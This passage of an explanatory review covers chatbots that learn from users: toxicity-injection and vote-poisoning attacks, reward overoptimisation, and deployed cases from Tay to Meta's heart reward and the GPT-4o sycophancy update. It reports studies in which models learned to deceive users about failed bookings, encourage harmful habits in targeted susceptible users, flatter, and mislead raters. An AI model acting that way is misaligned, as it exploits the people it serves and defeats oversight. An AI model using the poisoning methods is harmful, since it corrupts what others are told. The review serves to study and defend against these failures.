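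### Copying hostile users

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, tested how hostile users affect chatbots that learn by imitation. They retrained two small chatbots on user turns alone, as Hancock and colleagues had done. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and in some conversations an automated hostile user wrote toxic messages. The table shows how often the retrained chatbots gave a toxic reply to a harmless message.

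| Conversations with a hostile user | Chatbot trained on everyday dialogues | Small version of BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 7.6% |

The rates of toxic replies stayed below the share of conversations with a hostile user, which fits the theory that an imitator copies a behaviour about as often as it occurs. They also depended on how well the abuse fitted the conversation. When the hostile user wrote random lines from a collection of abusive posts, attacking even 30% of conversations led to toxic replies only 1.5% and 0.6% of the time. *Optimus* (2025), which presents a defence against such attacks, states that a chatbot can become toxic when about 1% of its training data is toxic. But in the experiment by Weeks and colleagues, an attack on 1% of conversations led to at most one toxic reply to 500 harmless messages.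 Their detector missed about a third of toxic messages in testing, so the true rates were probably somewhat higher.

Weeks and colleagues left out the satisfaction filter, which might have caught some of the insults. They tested filters for toxic language and found that attackers can weaken these filters considerably by adapting their wording. Attackers could also make a chatbot toxic only when a certain phrase came up, although this was harder than similar attacks on classifiers.

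### What one user's votes can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single hostile user, with access only to the chat window and the voting buttons, could teach a model falsehoods that it would repeat to everybody. Such a user can only approve or reject what the chatbot itself has written, which might make votes seem safer than text. The main experiments mixed 200 hostile votes with 1,800 ordinary ratings and used them to train an open model, Zephyr-7B, with KTO, a method that learns from single ratings.

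When choosing between two statements, the trained model picked a false one about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model also chose insecure code over secure code 53% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities wouldn't have revealed the attack.

Ordinary votes did little to reduce the effect of hostile ones. With 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile votes all influence the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. The number of hostile votes therefore mattered more than their share.

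The attack was much weaker when the model answered freely. With a few hundred hostile votes, it didn't repeat the invented facts or the false news at all. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were hostile, it did so in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of its solutions, presumably because the model already knew how to write such code and the votes only had to make it prefer to. With DPO instead of KTO, the effect on claims about the invented animal was only about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that models trained with DPO on planted preference data learned to rank that data as the attacker wanted, but that this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

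Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems. Methods that score users, like those of Ju and colleagues, should fairly easily detect one account that votes hundreds of times for the same claim, but an attacker could spread the votes over many accounts.

### Optimising too far

Reward learning can also go wrong when all the feedback is honest. A reward model makes mistakes, and optimisation favours the answers that the model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, measured how this problem develops. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models.

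As optimisation continued, the learned score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and its starting version. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the change in the true score:

best of n answers: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's mistakes count as optimisation continues. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of about 150 answers then gives d = 2 and the largest possible gain, 1.0. Picking the best of 60,000 gives d = 3.2 and a gain of only 0.66, even though the chosen answer has a higher learned score. Gao and colleagues chose the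 formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it at 60,000.

The decline suggests that the reward model's errors are worse for the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds. Rating mistakes can't explain it, since the large model always preferred the answer that it scored higher. Purely random errors in the learned scores can't explain it either. If those errors varied as much as true quality, for example, half of every gain in the learned score would be real, so the true score would still rise, but more slowly.

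Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model was less useful than expected. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't raise the true score at a given distance from that model.

Later research has found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the true score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before training completes one pass through the data.

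To reduce overoptimisation, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends combining several reward models, so that an error in one is less likely to give a bad answer a high score. Another approach is to collect new comparisons of the optimised chatbot's answers and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated this for four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. The decline became smaller but didn't disappear, and most versions improved little after the third round. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

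Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Optimising beyond K ≈ log M brings no benefit and may do harm, because M comparisons are enough to rank only about √(2M) answers against one another, or about 1,400 for a million comparisons. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations, so ten times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only about 8%.

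In tests that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, including when the labels contained random errors. The tests didn't include a bias shared by raters, which would already be part of the "true" score.

### Rewards for influencing the user

A chatbot can also raise its ratings by changing what users believe or want. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them with KTO, and repeated the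 process.

| What the user wanted | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| To talk about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | Encourage it |
| To book a ticket, with a tool that always failed | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
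| A view on a political question | Agreement | Agree even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Similar training also made other models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters. When a trained chatbot reasoned in writing before it replied, its reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the team repeated the first test with only 2% of users responding this way. Notes about each user in the chatbot's context described these 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in this group while giving everybody else sensible advice. In a version where half of the users were susceptible, it even learned to tell them apart by their favourite colour. When the notes contained no clue, it used the conversation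 and gave harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

The team tried two remedies. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Having GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. With the filter, the chatbot in the booking test stopped claiming false successes but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

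Standard tests also missed the problem. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and they scored the same when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the test scores without making the chatbots much safer for the people they had learned to exploit.

These experiments show what training can produce, but not how often it does so. No real users took part, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people in a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about whether factual answers and computer programs were correct. Those models had no information about their raters, whereas a chatbot that learns from its users often has a good deal of information about the person whose approval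 it is trained to win.

### The two methods under attack

Hostile users can influence a chatbot through the messages they write if it copies user turns, or through the responses they approve if it uses reward learning. Copying gives them more control, since they choose every word. But reward learning can amplify their influence, which imitation generally doesn't.

Only reward learning encourages the chatbot to influence its judge. If a manipulative answer earns a thumbs-up, training makes that answer more likely. When a chatbot learns by copying user turns, its own messages are only context, so training doesn't reinforce manipulative ones, with or without a satisfaction filter.

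This protection disappears when a chatbot imitates its own approved answers. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations and got similar results, although training was slower and less reliable. Hindsight training may be vulnerable too, since a pleased reply can make the preceding answer more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that if a model keeps adapting to its users, they could gradually steer it towards unsafe behaviour.

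As with honest feedback, no experiment has directly compared the two methods. With a tenth of the data hostile, Weeks and colleagues' chatbots, which learned by copying text, gave toxic replies about 3% of the time when replying freely. Hillel and colleagues' model, which learned from votes, chose a false statement 65% of the time when given two options. These figures don't show that votes are more dangerous than copied text, because the tasks, models and attackers' aims were different. Ju and colleagues noted in 2022 that trolls might exploit copying, comments and ratings in different ways, and called for further study. A fair test would have to use both messages and votes from the same hostile users.

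## Deployed chatbots that learned from their users

Anyone can talk to a public chatbot, so its history shows how real users behave. But the causes of any change are harder to identify than in a laboratory study, where researchers choose who talks to the chatbot and usually change one thing at a time. Developers of public chatbots often alter the model, the training data and the interface together, without keeping the old version running for comparison, and some never publish how their chatbot learns.

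### Cleverbot and Tay

Cleverbot, which the British programmer Rollo Carpenter put online in 2008, copies its users' replies. When somebody types a message, it searches its record of past conversations for a time when it said something similar, and reuses what the person replied. If it once asked a visitor "Do you like cheese?" and the visitor wrote "Only on toast," the next person to ask Cleverbot about cheese may get the same answer.

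At a festival in India in 2011, voters judged Cleverbot 59.3% human, compared with 63.3% for real people. Cleverbot handled only one or two conversations at a time there, while the public version splits its computing power among thousands of conversations, so ordinary visitors probably saw a weaker performance. The vote suggests that lines borrowed from earlier users can sound human, but it didn't measure whether they were true or useful.

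Microsoft's Tay is the best-known warning about learning from users, although Microsoft never fully explained how it learned. The company released the chatbot, which wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to its website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay would get "smarter" the more people chatted with it. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist, sexist or Holocaust-denying, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and, according to the BBC's report *Tay*, blamed a "coordinated attack".

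Many of the offensive tweets came from users who told Tay to repeat after them. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether repeating was a built-in command or something Tay had learned. If it was built in, those tweets aren't evidence of learning. Other tweets weren't repetitions, such as Tay's answer "It was made up" when somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened. Tay may have picked this up from users that day, or from text Microsoft had given it before release. Hostile users clearly could get Tay to write what they wanted, but we can only infer that they did so by retraining it.

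### A game that copied its players

The fantasy role-playing game LIGHT is a much better documented case. Shuster and colleagues, then at Facebook, treated every line a player wrote as "gold", meaning a correct example to copy.

In each mini-game, the player and the chatbot received characters, backstories and a location, and sent each other six messages apiece. A separate model awarded the player stars for lines that fitted the conversation, which counted towards badges and a place on a leaderboard. The player could then start another mini-game or leave. The team paid for advertisements but not for players, so a line from the game cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker. The chatbot chose its replies from a stock of lines that the team had checked for offensive language, so players couldn't make it write new insults.

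The first version of the model learned only from crowdworkers' dialogues. The team then retrained it twice on what players had written. By the time the team fixed the dataset, 13,188 people had taken part. As with the self-feeding chatbot, accuracy is how often the model picked the real next message from 20 candidates.

| Round | Players' lines in the training data | Game conversations | Crowdworkers' dialogues | Crowdworkers' dialogues in new locations |
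|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81.6% | 87.1% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 50,982 | 84.6% | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 230,992 | 87.6% | 87.7% | 83.5% |

Accuracy rose by six points on game conversations and by about one point or less on the others, so the model mostly learned how players talk. Compared with crowdworkers, players used "ur" 93 times as often, "smiles" 13 times as often and "stab" more than 8 times as often, and they wrote less about farms and harvests.

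Training on players' lines also produced a more accurate model than training on the same number of crowdworkers' lines (83.6% versus 80.6% on game conversations). Hancock and colleagues had found the opposite, but in both studies the better training data came from the same kind of conversation as the test data.

The strongest evidence from LIGHT comes from players' decisions to continue. The game picked a model at random for each mini-game and recorded whether the player then started another. Players continued 68% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Averaged over several versions of the chatbot, adding the first 50,982 player lines to the training data raised this share by 1.3 percentage points (±0.7). Because models were assigned at random, the gain can't be due to one model having met keener players. Copying users therefore made the chatbot slightly more enjoyable, an effect the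 self-feeding chatbot's experiments had not tested.

Other changes had larger effects. The share rose by 2.6 points when the team trained the model not to repeat earlier messages, and by 2.5 points when it controlled how generic the replies were. Replacing the single option at the end of each mini-game with a menu of ways to continue raised the share by 3.3 points with the same model. If the team had introduced the menu and the players' lines at the same time and compared only before and after, it could have credited the lines with a gain that came mostly from the menu.

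The team also tried filtering the players' lines by the stars from each mini-game, which measure how well the player's own lines fitted the conversation. This is closer to what imitation requires than a satisfaction filter is. High-scoring mini-games were more useful per example, but the low-scoring ones still helped on balance. Discarding those with fewer than 6 stars lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 86.7%, and discarding those with fewer than 9 lowered it to 85.4%. This happened even though the test conversations all had at least 9 stars, which should have favoured the filter.

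Copying the chatbot's own lines worked much worse than copying the players' lines, with 74.0% accuracy on game conversations compared with 86.1%. This agrees with the results for the self-feeding chatbot.

The researchers compared versions of the model with 90 million and 622 million parameters. The share of players who continued was 3.2 percentage points lower with the larger version. To find out why, the researchers had crowdworkers hold about 90 conversations with each.

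| Problem, as a share of the chatbot's messages | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted itself | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Confused its character or location | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Went off topic | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Was repetitive or boring | 2.1% | 5.3% |

The larger model made fewer mistakes but was boring more than twice as often, and its messages were two words shorter on average. The crowdworkers gave both models almost the same overall rating, 3.67 and 3.69. They were paid to finish the conversation, while players could leave if they got bored.

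### Cobot's rewards and punishments

Reward learning from the public began earlier, in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that opened in 1990. It is set in a mansion, where people chat and type actions such as hugging one another. Cobot, a program in the mansion's busy Living Room, answered questions about who talked to whom. It was already popular when its developers added reinforcement learning in May 2000.

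From then on, it also did something unprompted every few minutes, choosing from nine actions that included introducing two people, starting a topic, beginning a word game and staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. Hugs and spanks also counted as rewards and punishments, but carried less weight. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) report that the chatbot received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users in five months.

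Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and combined those of the people in the room. The developers expected a few enthusiasts to supply most of the feedback, and didn't want them to determine how Cobot behaved towards everyone. A few users did spend a lot of time training it. Many others showed no clear preference for any action, but Cobot learned the preferences of users who had them. Its choice of actions changed noticeably when the most dedicated trainers were present.

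Cobot's developers concluded that average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, was misleading for their system. People got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. A falling reward could therefore mean that Cobot was getting worse, or that its users had nothing left to correct. Cobot also credited each reward to its latest unprompted action, even when the user was reacting to its answer to a question.

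*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how the program also learned by imitation. It observed how people responded to one another's actions and used this to choose its own responses. Imitation was sensible here because Cobot took part in the room's social life much as the users did. Cobot also changed that social life. Once it began to publish statistics, some people competed for a higher place on its list of favourite playmates. The developers point out that nobody could repeat the experiment, since the community would never be in the same state again.

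### BlenderBot 3 and the public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any of its messages a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

In early results from public use of BlenderBot 3, people liked 4.0% of the messages from the largest version and 3.4% of those from a much smaller one. But Shuster and colleagues warn in their report that they collected the two sets of ratings at different times, so differences between the users may explain the gap.

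A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 of the public conversations. Users had rated fewer than one in twenty of the chatbot's messages. To check how reliable these ratings were, the team had three crowdworkers judge a sample of messages and took the majority verdict.

| User's reaction to the chatbot's message | Crowdworkers called the message good |
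|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up gave little information about a message's quality, since most messages were good anyway. A thumbs-down was more informative, but crowdworkers still approved of more than half of the messages that users had called nonsensical. The crowdworkers may have been more lenient than the users, or may have missed a problem that mattered to the user.

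Crowdworkers judged 66% of the users' messages good, compared with 83% of BlenderBot's. When the team excluded conversations in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages, the figures rose to 75% for users and 86% for the chatbot. Some of the users' supposed faults are acceptable in a person. The most common was ignoring the chatbot's last message, which people are free to do when it bores them, but a chatbot that copied those messages would learn to ignore its users.

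LIGHT's assumption that players write good lines therefore doesn't hold for every chatbot used for small talk. The setting seems to matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues note that a role-playing game with a score encourages people to write well. They also saw far less hostility among BlenderBot's first users, recruited through a small advertisement, than after the launch made the news, when many users wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive.

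The team used the public conversations to train a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot in several ways. This is probably the closest published comparison between copying users and learning from judgements on the same public chatbot. To learn from judgements, the team trained a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, crowdworkers' verdicts and existing safety data. The crowdworkers' verdicts were the most useful ratings. A reward model trained on about 23,000 of them matched crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 88.8% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one trained on 94,000 thumbs ratings from users. The test favours the crowdworkers' data because crowdworkers also supplied the answers counted as correct.

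The chatbot learned from good messages by ordinary imitation. For bad messages, the team used the Cringe loss. At each token of a bad message, this method picks an alternative from the model's own most likely choices and trains the model to make the bad token less probable relative to it. The chatbot learned mostly from stored messages that people or software had labelled good or bad, so this isn't standard RLHF.

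The table shows the share of the resulting replies that the reward model approved and how many words the replies had in common with answers written by members of the research lab. All versions below the second row also trained on the public datasets.

| Added to the training data | Approved by reward model | Overlap with written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
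| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the chatbot's messages | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Chatbot's messages with users' thumbs | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Chatbot's messages that the reward model approved | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| The same, plus those it rejected | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, repeated for a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Imitating users made the chatbot worse on both measures, while learning from the reward model's ratings made it better. The first measure is partly circular, because the reward model that selected the training examples also scored the results. The second measure, overlap with written answers, avoids this problem and ranks the same methods highest, though by smaller margins. The comparison also puts imitation at a disadvantage, because the team trained the chatbot to imitate all the users' messages, including hostile ones, without filtering for satisfaction.

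Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were not much use by themselves because they covered few messages and contained many errors, whereas the reward model could label every message. Imitating only the approved messages produced almost all of the gain on the first measure, and adding the rejected ones mainly improved the overlap with the written answers. Unlike the self-feeding chatbot, BlenderBot 3 improved by copying its own replies, probably because it was a much better chatbot and had a reward model trained on human judgments to select them.

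The training did not make the chatbot safer, even though the reward model had been trained on safety data. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Penalising unsafe replies wasn't enough because it didn't show the chatbot what to write instead, and the chatbot often became incoherent. It became safer when it was given examples of changing the subject after an unsafe message, along with examples that discouraged this in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, and the reward model rated as many replies acceptable in ordinary conversation as before.

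The team then applied the method to the full 175-billion-parameter model. After three rounds, crowdworkers called 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%. They judged replies to 213 real conversations that the team had selected as safe, so this figure doesn't cover hostile users.

Members of the public also tried the new version, called BlenderBot 3x. They gave a thumbs-up to 3.5% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 1.4%, compared with 2.1% and 1.6% for the old version. These ratings came from only 957 conversations. Users complained somewhat more often that the new version was nonsensical or repetitive, although crowdworkers had found it less so. The improvement can't be credited to users' feedback alone, because the team had also added crowdworkers' verdicts, safety data and hand-written rules for spotting poor replies, and excluded good examples from users who wrote unsafe messages.

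### Hearts as a reward

Meta later ran a cleaner test on a much larger service. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to get more "Love" reactions, the heart a user can add to a message by holding a finger on it. Only about one message in a thousand gets one.

The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. People who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A share ten percentage points higher corresponded to 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The correlation may arise because people who already like a chatbot both give more hearts and come back more often.

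The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. The model was biased against justified refusals, because users seldom give them hearts. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward model. A third reward model, trained on paid annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness. During training, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers at a time and learned from the best, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

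Before using this reward model for training, the researchers checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that the version had brought in public use. But those versions had not been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation didn't rule out overoptimisation.

The team then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each chatbot answered at least a million messages.

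| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The training increased the number of hearts people gave, by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The larger gain is convincing, but the smaller one is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages. That interval is probably too narrow, since the calculation treats every message as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

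Most visibly, the chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship advice and casual company. The new chatbots also scored somewhat lower on helpfulness, as measured by the reward model, and lower on safety.

The goodbyes show how a reward can train the wrong behavior even when users are sincere. People often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The heart probably expressed appreciation for the whole conversation, but the reward model learned to score farewells highly. The trained chatbots then tried to end conversations early and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one case, a user said hello and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the version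 with the higher weight kept saying goodbye in response to unclear messages.

Cobot had also received rewards meant for other actions, but those added noise, whereas Meta's reward model consistently scored farewells too highly.

Meta's test is the best public evidence that optimising for real users' reactions changes their behaviour, because it has a proper control group. However, it measured hearts, not whether people got better help or came back more often. The team warns that early goodbyes might reduce use in the long run. It suggests rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, and finds that trying several weights effectively limits the damage.

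### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A few days later, the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy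 in check. It added that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

The sycophancy, the new reward and the withdrawal are documented, but OpenAI's view of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed is a judgement. The company didn't publish the new reward's weight or results for a version without the reward. The explanation is plausible, since laboratory studies had already found that raters and reward models sometimes score agreeable answers above accurate ones. ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

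OpenAI had tested the update before release by giving a small group of users the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

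This test had a control group but still didn't reveal the problem. If users prefer flattery, measuring which model they prefer has the same bias as the ratings used in training, so a more flattering model will look like an improvement. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, OpenAI would have needed to compare two versions that differed only in that reward, as in Meta's experiment, using a measure that didn't depend on users' approval, such as how often each version endorsed a false claim.

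Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, called the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to stop a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good.

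According to the same account, which OpenAI wrote in May 2025, the company trained ChatGPT's models by supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers from people or existing models, and then by reinforcement learning. Whether users liked the answers was one of several rewards, alongside correctness, helpfulness and safety. The account doesn't show how OpenAI weighs users' ratings in its 2026 models.
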